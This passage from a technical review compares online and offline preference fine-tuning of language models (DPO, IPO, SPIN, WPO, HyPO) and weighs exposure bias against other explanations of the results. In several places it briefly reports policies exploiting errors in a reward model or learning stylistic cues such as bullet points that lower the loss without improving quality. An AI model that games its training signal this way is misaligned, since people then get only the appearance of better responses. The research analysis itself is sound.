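Pan and colleagues go further and claim that a gradient step doesn't change the probability of a response that the data-generating distribution never produces. Kim and colleagues state the same result. If it holds, DPO could never raise the probability of a good response missing from the data. Both papers find that the probability of a response that does appear rises if it wins more often than the model's implicit rewards predict, and falls if it wins less often.

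The claim about missing responses can't be literally true, because probabilities add up to 1. In the three-response example with separate scores, the unseen response's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.41 although its score never changed. An unseen response's probability can also rise. If the chosen response starts at 0.05, the rejected one at 0.6 and the unseen one at 0.35, the unseen response reaches 0.50 by the time the ratio of chosen to rejected has grown tenfold. Song and colleagues also saw the average probability of unseen responses rise in a simulation with 500 responses and no shared features. Pan and colleagues miss this effect in their proof because they update each response's log-probability separately, as if the others had no effect on it.

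In a language model, shared opening tokens and shared parameters also link responses. For example, raising the probability of "Yes, 9677 is prime" also raises that of "Yes, 9677 has no factors", even if the second response isn't in the data. Kim and colleagues' experiment shows some of this. After one update on a single pair, unrelated responses barely changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more probable. When they trained on many pairs at once, many of the chosen responses lost probability, which also doesn't follow from their theorem. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses.

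No term in the DPO loss evaluates a response that is missing from the dataset. Training on other responses will still change that response's probability, but the loss does not measure whether the change is an improvement.

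## Experiments comparing self-generated and dataset responses in preference fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning usually works better when the model trains on its own responses than on a fixed dataset, though in some experiments it worked worse. On one summarisation task, Swamy and colleagues found that the win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher with the model's own responses. Exposure bias could explain this difference, but so could the quality, labels or style of the responses, which also change when the model's own responses replace the dataset's.

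### Fresh and stale samples

In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues tested how much it matters that training responses come from the current model. Their simplest test was a bandit problem with a 100-token vocabulary, one-token prompts and ten-token responses. The learner received the exact reward, so errors in a reward model couldn't affect the result. They ran two versions, one where the reference policy almost never generated the best responses and one where the best responses were close to what it usually generated.

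The model generated a batch of responses, trained on it in small portions, and then generated another batch. With large batches, the later updates used responses from an outdated policy. For the same total number of responses, smaller batches worked better in both versions, but these outdated responses did much less harm when the best responses were already likely.

The next tests used language models and a learned reward model, with a true reward that depended only on response length. When shorter was better, PPO (a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm) improved faster with batches of 64 or 128 responses than with 192 or 256. When the best length was the dataset's average, batch size hardly mattered. In a third version, the researchers truncated 95% of the responses in the preference data so that they no longer resembled the model's own. Fresh samples then gave an even larger advantage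 in the reward model's scores.

Fresh samples also worked better on AlpacaFarm with Pythia-1.4B. The researchers compared offline DPO with an online version that samples responses from the current model and ranks them with a reward model. The online version learned faster and ended up better in the two length tasks where good responses were initially unlikely. In the third task, all the methods did about equally well.

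Exposure bias could produce this pattern, because a policy will write prefixes that are rare in old data only if it has to move far from its starting point. A simpler explanation is that good responses are rare in the old samples and more common in samples from an improved policy, which gives the model more of them to learn from. In the task where shorter is better, the ideal response has no tokens, so learning to recover from bad prefixes can hardly explain the improvement there.

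Training on slightly old samples often does no harm. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one. Fine-tuning on the best of several samples improved with a second update, although too many updates made it worse. Tajwar and colleagues think reuse doesn't hurt PPO because PPO limits the influence of responses that the current policy has moved away from.

### The same loss, online and offline

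Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training with the same loss. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between the two log-probability ratios towards a fixed target:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-c\right)^2$$

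where $c$ is a constant. The offline version took its pairs from a dataset. The online version sampled pairs from the current policy, and a preference model trained on the same dataset chose the winners.

The tests covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. A separate "golden" preference model, which stood in for human judgement, compared each trained policy with a fixed opponent. Under any method, longer training can move a policy further from the starting model, so the researchers compared policies at the same KL divergence from that model.

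As the policies moved away from the starting model, their win rates rose at first, then fell because the policies began to exploit errors in the training signal. Online training generally had higher win rates than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its best policy beat the best offline policy on all four datasets. The differences were larger for summarisation and helpfulness. The offline results included many hyperparameter settings and the online results only one, so tuning probably doesn't explain the gap.

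Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations:

- Online training sees a wider variety of responses.
- The responses in the offline dataset are too poor.
- The preference model is better than the offline policy at telling good responses from bad ones.
- The problem comes from losses that contrast two responses.
- Larger policies would close the gap.

None of these explained the gap convincingly. It remained when the loss didn't contrast responses and when the policies were larger. The third explanation failed because offline policies were better than online ones at classifying pairs as chosen or rejected but wrote worse responses, and the two abilities had little correlation.

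Exposure bias would produce this result if offline training improved how well the model ranks the dataset's responses but not how well it continues its own text. Likelihood displacement would also produce it, because a model can rank every pair in the dataset correctly while shifting probability to bad responses outside the dataset.

Offline training improved when the researchers generated its data with a policy close to the starting model. They note that this imitates the first stage of online training. They used T5 models and public datasets, and caution that state-of-the-art models might behave differently.

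### Why sampling should make no difference in theory

These results are puzzling. Online training used no additional human judgements, so the two approaches should give the same policy under the idealised conditions of Swamy and colleagues' equivalence proof.

DPO and reinforcement learning both fit the preference comparisons with the same loss, but DPO fits a policy through its implicit reward, while reinforcement learning first fits a separate reward model. If the reward model can represent the same set of rewards that policies can imply, and there is only one best fit, both methods find the same reward, apart from a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. DPO's policy is already the best one for that reward, so reinforcement learning on sampled responses has the same policy as its optimum.

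In the earlier example with rewards of 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", the best policy at $\beta = 1$ outputs "Yes" 54% of the time. If "Yes" wins 73% of comparisons, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for those rewards, DPO also stops at 54%, because the implicit rewards of the two answers differ by 1 at that probability.

The result doesn't depend on how many comparisons there are or which responses they cover. But if coverage is poor, many solutions fit the data equally well. The theorem then shows only that the two methods have the same set of solutions, and training may still lead them to different ones. The separately trained reward model might generalise better to unseen responses than the policy does.

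Swamy and colleagues add that sampling isn't strictly necessary even with a reward model, because one could in principle calculate the best policy by working backwards from all the finished responses. There are far too many to do this in practice, so sampling may still be a valuable way to find the ones that matter.

### Summarisation experiments

To find out where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens. They used 92,900 human comparisons of summaries from various models. They ran DPO with the same hyperparameters offline and online, so only the training pairs differed.

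For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the human comparisons ranked them. DPO then used the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries as a pair. The researchers sampled all the summaries before the first update, so the model trained on one round of self-generated responses instead of generating new ones throughout training.

GPT-4o preferred the results of online training to those of offline training, although both methods used the same number of updates. The gap of 10 to 12 points stayed roughly constant when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. After offline DPO, a round of training on new samples helped more than a second pass through the dataset. The online policy also scored better on the training objective, so GPT-4o's preferences can't fully explain the gap.

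The paper then examines several explanations for the gap. DPO's weak KL penalty probably contributes, but adding the missing penalty hasn't closed the gap in other experiments, and methods without a reference policy can also do well. Extra samples might make it easier to find a good policy, but nearly tripling the number of prompts used for online training barely changed the win rate.

A separate reward model predicted held-out human preferences better than a policy's implicit reward did, even though the reward model and the policy started from the same model and trained on the same comparisons. It was also better at picking the best of several new summaries. The separate reward model therefore gives a better signal, but these results don't show why it learned more from the same data.

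### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues' answer is that judging a response can be simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to score finished responses. A policy has to know, after every prefix, which next tokens lead to good ones. They express the difference with a value $Q$ for each possible next token $a$ after a prefix $s$. Leaving out the reference policy and setting $\beta = 1$, the best policy is

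$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \log\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }(s,a)} e^{r(y)}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward of the finished response. The value of a token therefore depends on every possible completion, and the model has to learn these values for all prefixes.

They compare this to a maze. A reward model trained on a few routes could learn that reaching the exit is good and walking through walls is bad, but a policy trained directly on routes would need evidence about which way to turn in every part of the maze.

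If neural networks need less data to learn simple functions, a simple reward model of people's preferences should take less data to learn than a policy would. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward, instead of every possible policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training restricted to those policies would give the same result, if the model class can represent the relevant policies and rewards. But they know of no convenient way to impose this restriction without first learning a reward model.

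The experiments gave some evidence that judging summaries is easy. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best summary as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was hardly better.

They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage if judging became as hard as writing. One test made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of five tokens. In that test, a round of online DPO improved the offline policy's win rate by at most about one point.

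Another test kept the usual summary length but used ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the model's summary, in the same order. A reward model would need the reference to score summaries this way, and a model that had the reference could copy it. As predicted, online training gave no improvement. Another pass of offline training slightly improved the score, so the policy hadn't already reached the maximum.

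### How this explanation compares with exposure bias

Swamy and colleagues doubt that language models learn to recover from mistakes, but their results don't rule out exposure bias, and one result fits it rather well.

In that experiment, new comparisons between two summaries from the supervised fine-tuned model replaced the original ones, with GPT-4o choosing the better summary, so the offline data consisted of the starting model's own responses. Online DPO from the same starting model no longer had a clear advantage over offline DPO. But training on another round of samples, drawn from the policy that offline DPO had produced, improved that policy further. The table compares the main results with what we would expect under each explanation.

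| Offline training data | Result of online training | If exposure bias is the cause | If judging is easier than writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' summaries | Clearly better than offline | Better | Better |
| The starting model's own summaries | About equal to offline | About equal | Better |
| The starting model's own summaries, then a new round of samples | Further improvement | Improvement | Improvement |
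| Two-word summaries written by GPT-4o | Almost no improvement | Little improvement | Little improvement |
| The starting model's own summaries, ranked by ROUGE-L | No improvement | Improvement, if the reward model is accurate | No improvement |

The second row favors the exposure bias explanation, since the advantage disappeared when both methods used the starting model's own responses. Swamy and colleagues consider the result unsurprising because online training only relabelled the same kind of samples. But if learning a reward model first makes the task easier, it should have helped here too.

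One weakness of this evidence is that GPT-4o both chose the winners in the offline data and judged the final summaries. Offline training therefore used the judge's own preferences, while online training used a reward model's imperfect approximation of them. This difference could have closed the gap even if the source of the responses didn't matter.

The two-word test doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because exposure bias would also have little effect on such short responses. A five-token response leaves few chances to make a mistake and then continue badly after it. The ROUGE-L test is better in this respect because it kept responses at their usual length. But a reward model that can't predict ROUGE-L labels new samples poorly, and training on the model's own prefixes probably wouldn't help if the labels are poor.

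The two explanations also overlap. The policy in the maze is hard to learn from recorded routes because they don't show what to do in places off those routes, which is very close to exposure bias. A reward model could provide a useful signal in those places, and sampling gets the policy to visit them. If so, online training needs both the reward model and sampling, and it doesn't make much sense to attribute its benefit to only one.

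### Mixing self-generated responses into a dataset

Pan and colleagues tested whether a small share of self-generated responses would be enough. They started from a supervised fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, so the researchers could vary the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately.

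They then replaced part of the data for 10% or 20% of the prompts. For each of these prompts, the starting model wrote eight responses, and the reward model picked the best one for the pair. The table shows the results, averaged over three runs. AlpacaEval 2 measures the win rate on general instructions, corrected for length, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

| Chosen responses | Self-generated share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
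|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Poor | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that reducing exposure bias increases the benefit of good data but can't make up for poor data, and they suggest that exposure bias may not always be essential. Yet when the chosen responses were good, replacing responses for only about 4,200 prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.9 points, although accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.9 points.

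The gain with poor data may be even smaller than it appears in the table. The baseline of 25.8 matches the result for chosen responses from the second-lowest quality level, but the average quality listed for them is that of the middle level. With middle-level chosen responses and the same rejected ones, the score was 26.7. Against that baseline, the gain at 10% would be 1.0 point instead of 1.9.

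It is harder to say whether the gains have much to do with exposure bias. Pan and colleagues use the term loosely for any effect of self-generated data, and they don't measure how the model continues its own text. Doubling the share of self-generated responses also didn't help further, though one might expect it to if the mismatch in prefixes were the main problem.

The paper's description of the procedure is also inconsistent. In the main text, the self-generated responses are the rejected ones. In the detailed procedure, a self-generated response that scores higher than the original chosen response replaces it, and the original becomes the rejected response. The replacements could therefore have improved the chosen responses as well as changing where the prefixes came from.

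The quality of the chosen responses had a large effect on its own. When the rejected responses were always the worst ones, improving the chosen responses from the second-lowest quality level to the highest raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen responses were always the best ones, changing the quality of the rejected responses moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. Widening the quality gap while keeping the chosen responses the same added just 0.8 to 1.4 points.

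Another experiment kept the best responses as the chosen ones and sampled every rejected response from the current model. This scored 37.6, compared with 36.5 for offline DPO with the worst responses rejected and 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. In this setting, DPO is nearly equivalent to supervised fine-tuning. If the model benefited from having its own mistakes among the rejected responses, replacing all of them should have helped at least as much as replacing 10%. The mixture may have scored higher because some of its chosen responses were self-generated, which would have shown the model good ways to continue its own prefixes, or just because its chosen responses were better.

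### When the model's own responses help and when they don't

Self-generated responses can be useful even when the reward model was trained on preferences in a different language. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B and the smaller aya-3B in seven European languages. Each model wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in every language, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. For DPO, the chosen response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was the one with the score closest to two standard deviations below the average.

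On open-ended tasks, the DPO-trained model's win rate against the original ranged across languages from 53.8% to 58.4% for EuroLLM-9B and from 55.5% to 66.3% for aya-3B. A different judge gave lower win rates, 51.1% to 56.9% for EuroLLM-9B and 47.4% to 54.9% for aya-3B, so the improvement in the smaller model is less certain.

Zhang and colleagues report that responses from other sources reduced the benefit, and that online training was no better than offline training on the model's own samples. These findings are compatible if the model changed little during training, because responses from the starting model would then still resemble its current ones. Both findings are consistent with exposure bias, but also with the view that a model learns more from comparing responses it might plausibly write.

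Training on self-generated responses did not by itself prevent a drop in performance. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train aya-3B on only the highest-scoring responses, its scores on a set of structured language tasks fell in every language, by as much as 10.6 points. DPO used the same kind of chosen responses but changed the scores by at most 0.6 points in either direction. DPO's use of rejected responses may explain the difference, but supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate 40 times as high, which could have caused much of the drop.

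For some models, dataset responses work better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that the model's own responses were three times as effective as dataset responses for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. They suggest that preference training has two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, a model benefits most from diverse responses. In the second, preference fine-tuning, high-quality responses matter more. They tested this on five models and two training methods, and developed a way to estimate the boundary between the stages.

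If they are right, a model in the early stage gets too little variety from its own samples, and missing good responses could hurt it more than matching prefixes helps. Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples matter most when good responses are unlikely, which seems to conflict with this, but their models sampled repeatedly and could approach the good responses in small steps. A single batch from a weak starting model doesn't allow that if it contains no responses worth preferring.

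### Differences in style between models

Training on pairs from different models can also fail because the style of the responses reveals which one is labeled as chosen. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) studied a way to make preference data without a judge. A larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller one writes every rejected response, assuming that the larger model's responses are better.

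OLMo2-1B was trained on the same prompts with two kinds of data. The original dataset used responses from many models, ranked by a language model. Each new dataset used responses from a single pair of models. The table shows how much each kind of data changed the scores, in percentage points.

| Test | Many models, ranked by a judge | One fixed pair of models (average of several pairs) |
|---|---|---|
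| Following instructions (IFEval) | +7.79 | −0.31 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.53 | +0.34 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | +0.60 | −1.12 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +6.29 | +0.50 |
| Average | +4.80 | −0.14 |

Curci and colleagues blame stylistic habits that have nothing to do with quality. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's responses with some feature, such as bullet points, and $p_r$ the share of the smaller model's. If the two models write independently, a classifier that looks only at this feature can identify the chosen response with an accuracy of

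$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, a classifier that looks only at bullet points can identify which model wrote a response 75% of the time. DPO can then reduce its loss by teaching the model to use more bullet points, even if its responses don't get better. More data from the same pair of models doesn't help, because the difference in style remains. When the responses come from many models, the one that uses more bullet points isn't always the one whose response is chosen, so bullet points predict the chosen response less reliably. Using responses from more models helped somewhat for most of the models trained, even without a judge.

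The two kinds of data were also labeled differently, so the comparison is imperfect. A judge evaluated each response in the original dataset, while model size alone determined the labels in the new datasets. Neither kind of data came from the model being trained, so exposure bias doesn't obviously explain the difference of almost five points.

Style could, however, explain some of the advantage of self-generated pairs. If both responses come from the same model, they have the same stylistic tendencies, so $p_c$ and $p_r$ are equal before labeling. A reward model can still introduce a bias, for example by preferring longer responses. But if every chosen response comes from an expert and every rejected response from the model, the two again have different sources, and DPO might learn the expert's formatting faster than it learns to avoid the model's mistakes.

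### What a direct test would have to measure

Most of these experiments change both the source of the prefixes and at least one other property of the data. Online training replaces the dataset's labels with those of a reward model. Sampling many responses and keeping the best and worst also changes the quality of the training responses. As the policy improves, its samples may include good responses that the dataset lacks, which would help even a model that continued every prefix equally well.

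Researchers could separate some of these effects by labelling both kinds of pairs with the same judge and matching them on quality, length and style. Coverage would be harder to match, since responses with different prefixes necessarily cover different parts of the space of possible responses. The REFUEL experiments that kept the user's questions the same came closer to separating the effects, since they changed only the source of the earlier replies. But they tested the effect of mistakes in those replies, not of mistakes within a single response.

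Even a perfectly matched comparison of win rates wouldn't show whether exposure bias had fallen. Suppose that before DPO, a model makes mistakes on 10% of tokens after dataset prefixes and 15% after its own. If DPO lowers these rates to 6% and 9%, the model will probably win more comparisons, but its error rate is still 1.5 times as high on its own prefixes as on dataset prefixes. If DPO instead lowers them to 9% and 10%, exposure bias has almost disappeared, although the model makes more mistakes on its own prefixes than in the first case.

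In the experiments above, researchers scored finished responses or checked how well a model could distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. None of them compared errors after the two kinds of prefix before and after DPO. This comparison would be easiest on tasks where a program can check each step, such as the running totals that Sinha and colleagues used.

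## Changing DPO to use the model's own responses

Researchers have changed DPO in several ways to train the model on its own responses, or to make up for their absence. For exposure bias, the most important difference between these methods is whether the model's own responses can be the preferred ones, because a model learns to recover from its mistakes mainly from preferred responses that contain a mistake and then recover from it.

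### Online and iterative DPO

The most direct change is to replace the fixed pairs with new ones in a loop:

1. The current model writes two responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A person, a reward model or another language model picks the better one.
3. The training program updates the model with the DPO loss on these pairs.
4. The updated model writes the next batch.

"Online DPO" usually refers to many small batches and "iterative DPO" to a few large rounds. In both, the model generates responses, a judge compares them, and the model is trained on the resulting preferences. Offline DPO does only the training step, using preferences that were already collected. Generating responses is slow because the model writes one token at a time, and comparing them requires a judge who is available throughout training.

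Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds of this loop in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, using Pythia-1.4B to summarise forum posts. In each round, the model wrote two summaries of every post and a larger reward model labelled them. With the usual 116,000 or so training posts and 128 pairs per update, a round has about 900 updates, so the last update uses summaries the model wrote about 900 updates earlier.

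The online model kept improving from round to round, while an offline model trained for five epochs on the first round's pairs levelled off early and then got worse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prefixes, because the online model also saw five times as many labelled pairs. Drawing new pairs from the starting model in every round would have controlled for that.

In general chat, three rounds raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 32.0% to 39.8% after the first round, 43.2% after the second, and 45.4% after the third. Three epochs of off-policy DPO reached 41.3%, but that model scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA (57.2% against 55.5%).

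The loop also requires a choice of reference policy. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the effect of the reward compounds. In the earlier example, the reference policy answered "Yes" 30% of the time, and the best policy at $\beta = 1$ did so 54% of the time. That is the result after one round. Replacing the reference every round would raise it to 76% after two rounds and 98.5% after five. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original reference policy. In their experiment, REBEL, which replaces the reference each round, peaked at 43.8% on AlpacaEval 2 in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, a small drop in the direction they predicted.

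### How coverage improves from one round to the next

The same paper offers a theory of why new samples help. It treats a whole response as one action and assumes that every policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of features of the response, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. Coverage here is a number $C$ that compares how much the features vary. It is the smallest number such that, in every direction, the best policy's features vary at most $C$ times as much as those of the policy that writes the samples.

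Suppose the only feature is whether a response checks its arithmetic. The best policy checks in half its responses, which gives the feature a variance of 0.25. The starting model checks in 1% of its responses, which gives a variance of 0.0099, so $C$ is about 25. Two responses from the starting model differ in this feature only 2% of the time, and the other 98% of comparisons give no information about whether checking helps. If the first round raises the share to 20%, two responses differ 32% of the time and $C$ falls to 1.6. The second round therefore teaches the model much more than the first from the same number of comparisons.

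Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. Let $r_k$ be a limit on how far the weights are from the best ones after round $k$, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$. With $n$ comparisons per round, they show that

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\propto\; \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. A smaller error improves coverage, which makes the next error smaller still.

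To reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, an offline method needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. Online DPO needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$. Here $R$ limits how far the best weights can be from the starting ones, and $C$ is now the worst coverage within that distance. If we ignore the constants, which are large, $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 3.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ give 100,000 comparisons offline and about 3,600 online.

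The paper calls this an exponential separation, but that applies only to the factor that multiplies $C$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the figures are 10 million offline and about 120,000 online. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks further, both grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the online advantage stays at a factor of $C/R^2$, or about 80.

The proof assumes that the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that the policy class contains the best policy, and that the best policy's responses vary in every feature. It also assumes that coverage doesn't worsen too abruptly as the policy moves away from the best one. The first batch must be large enough to overcome the starting model's poor coverage, and $C$ can grow exponentially with $R$. If the starting model almost never checks its arithmetic, the loop may never start improving it.

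A variant in the same paper suggests that results depend on how informative the samples are, regardless of their source. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen before training to cover all the features well. It needs only two rounds, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on $C$. However, finding the fixed distribution requires knowing the features of every possible response, which is impractical for text.

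This theory does not involve exposure bias, because its policies score finished responses and never continue a prefix. Online training still performs better, so better results from online DPO are not enough to show that exposure bias has fallen. In a real language model, online DPO also trains the model to continue its own prefixes, with a preferred response to learn from, so both the advantage found in the theory and a reduction in exposure bias may contribute.

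### Which responses to compare

Sampling both responses from the current policy may not be the best choice. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) studied how fast DPO's implicit rewards approach the true ones. They assumed that every response has its own adjustable score and that the gradient is exact.

For a pair whose rewards differ by $z$, the correction in each update is roughly proportional to the remaining error times the slope of the sigmoid at $z$. The slope is 0.25 at $z = 0$ and 0.20 at $z = 1$, so pairs with a large difference in reward improve more slowly. The solution is to sample those pairs more often, in proportion to

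$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$$

When the program samples all responses equally often, the error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$. With the corrected sampling, it is at most $0.5^{2^T-1}$. After five updates, these bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000000005.

The ideal sampler needs the true rewards, so Shi and colleagues replace them with the model's implicit rewards. They draw some pairs from the current policy $\pi$ as usual. In the other pairs, one response comes from a policy proportional to $\pi^{3/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2}$, which exaggerates what training has changed so far. The other response comes from a policy proportional to $\pi^{1/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}$, which undoes half of that change. For example, if the reference policy answers "Yes" 30% of the time and the current policy does so 54% of the time, these two policies answer "Yes" 66% and 41% of the time.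 For long responses, they approximate the two policies by mixing the current and reference models' scores for each token.

The table shows how often the trained model beat the reference model on test prompts after three rounds.

| Where the pairs come from | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference policy | 78.7% | 82.1% |
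| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Mixture by Shi and colleagues | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The paper describes a procedure in which every method gets new pairs each round, including the one that samples from the reference policy. This largely avoids the problem of unequal data in the summarisation experiment, and the current policy's responses still gave an advantage of about five points. However, the same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from exploiting its errors.

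Exposure bias explains only part of this pattern. If it is the cause, the reference policy's samples should become less useful as the model moves away from that policy. On Safe-RLHF, the advantage of sampling from the current policy grew from 0.6 points after two rounds to 5.0 after three, but on Iterative-Prompt it shrank from 6.3 to 4.5. The best method also trained partly on responses whose frequencies matched neither model's, which is hard to explain if matching the model's own prefixes matters most.

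### Rejecting the model's own responses

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) needs no judge because it always labels the dataset's response as preferred and the model's own as rejected. After training, the model can write new responses for another round. At first sight, this should reduce exposure bias, because half of the training prefixes come from the model.

But as we saw earlier, Swamy and colleagues proved that a simplified version makes the same updates on average as supervised fine-tuning. That version replaces DPO's $-\log\sigma$ with a linear loss and samples the rejected responses from the current policy, so its gradient is

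$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim D}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. The second is zero, for the same reason that a model learns nothing from its own unfiltered samples. This holds for any policy class.

We can check this on the first token of the answer about 9677. Suppose the dataset's answer starts with "Yes" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3. The chosen response pushes the logit of "Yes" up by $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. Among the rejected responses, 30% start with "Yes" and push its logit down by 0.7, while 70% start with "No" and push it up by 0.3. The average push from the rejected responses is $-0.3\times 0.7 + 0.7\times 0.3 = 0$.

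The ordinary DPO loss behaves almost the same way when $\beta$ is small. If $z$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, then

$$-\log\sigma(z) \;\approx\; \log 2 - \frac{z}{2} \qquad\text{for small } z$$

and $z$ is proportional to $\beta$. Suppose that training has made the chosen response's log-probability ratio 20 higher than the rejected one's. At $\beta = 0.01$, $z$ is 0.2 and the pair has a weight of 0.45, close to the 0.5 that every pair starts with. At $\beta = 0.1$, $z$ is 2 and the weight is only 0.12. Pan and colleagues show that DPO with a small $\beta$ and rejected responses from the current model nearly reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which fits the similar scores of the two in their experiment.

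To the extent this approximation holds, SPIN has the same exposure bias as supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to say "No" less often, but the updates to what it says after a mistaken "No" cancel out.

The cancellation is not exact in practice. With a larger $\beta$, the loss pushes hardest against samples whose probability has risen more than that of the dataset's response, which may stop the model from drifting into strange text. If the rejected responses come from an earlier round, training also makes the model less likely to respond as it did then. Neither effect trains the model to continue well after a mistake, so any gain would have to come from avoiding bad continuations or from generalisation.

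### Correcting for the source of a fixed dataset

Weighted preference optimization (WPO), a method from 2024, needs no new responses. It gives more weight to pairs that the current model might have written, using the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad w(x,y) = \pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The weight is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the gradient treats it as a constant. If the tokens of one response have a probability of 0.8 each and those of another 0.4, the first gets twice the weight.

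This correction is much weaker than true importance weighting. If both responses have 200 tokens, the model is $2^{200}$ times as likely to write the first one, and WPO reduces that to a factor of 2. This keeps a few pairs from dominating training, as length-adjusted weights do in reinforcement learning, but it leaves most of the mismatch. WPO also doesn't divide by the probability the dataset's source gave the response, so whatever is common in the dataset still counts more.

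All the prefixes in WPO still come from the dataset, but the method gives more weight to those the model is more likely to write. This should reduce exposure bias somewhat if the dataset contains enough such prefixes. WPO's published tests measured win rates, which can also rise because the method gives less weight to responses too unlike the model's own to be useful.

HyPO, the remedy that Song and colleagues proposed for DPO's missing KL penalty, does use new samples. It keeps the DPO loss on the dataset's pairs and adds a multiple of the KL divergence from the reference policy, estimated on responses from the current model. The gradient of that term is

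$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

HyPO's KL term works like a policy gradient that penalises responses that are more probable under the current policy than under the reference policy. Calculating this penalty doesn't require a judge, so HyPO has to sample responses but doesn't need labels for them.

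HyPO trains on the model's own prefixes, but its penalty there only pulls the model back towards the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy corrects itself 10% of the time after a mistaken "No", and offline DPO has lowered this to 1%. The penalty pushes the rate back towards 10%, but not above it. HyPO can therefore prevent preference training from making recovery worse, but it leaves the exposure bias that the reference policy already had. On the summarisation task, Song and colleagues reported higher win rates than with DPO and a smaller divergence from the reference policy. The penalty is designed to reduce this divergence, and a smaller divergence doesn't show whether the model continues its own text any better.

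### Training a model to revise its answers

In *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) name exposure bias as a motivation for their method, SRPO. A language model can't delete an early mistake, but it can rewrite the whole response. SRPO trains one model both to answer a prompt and to improve a draft included in its input.

The training data are ordinary preference pairs. With the rejected response $y_l$ as the draft, part of the loss is

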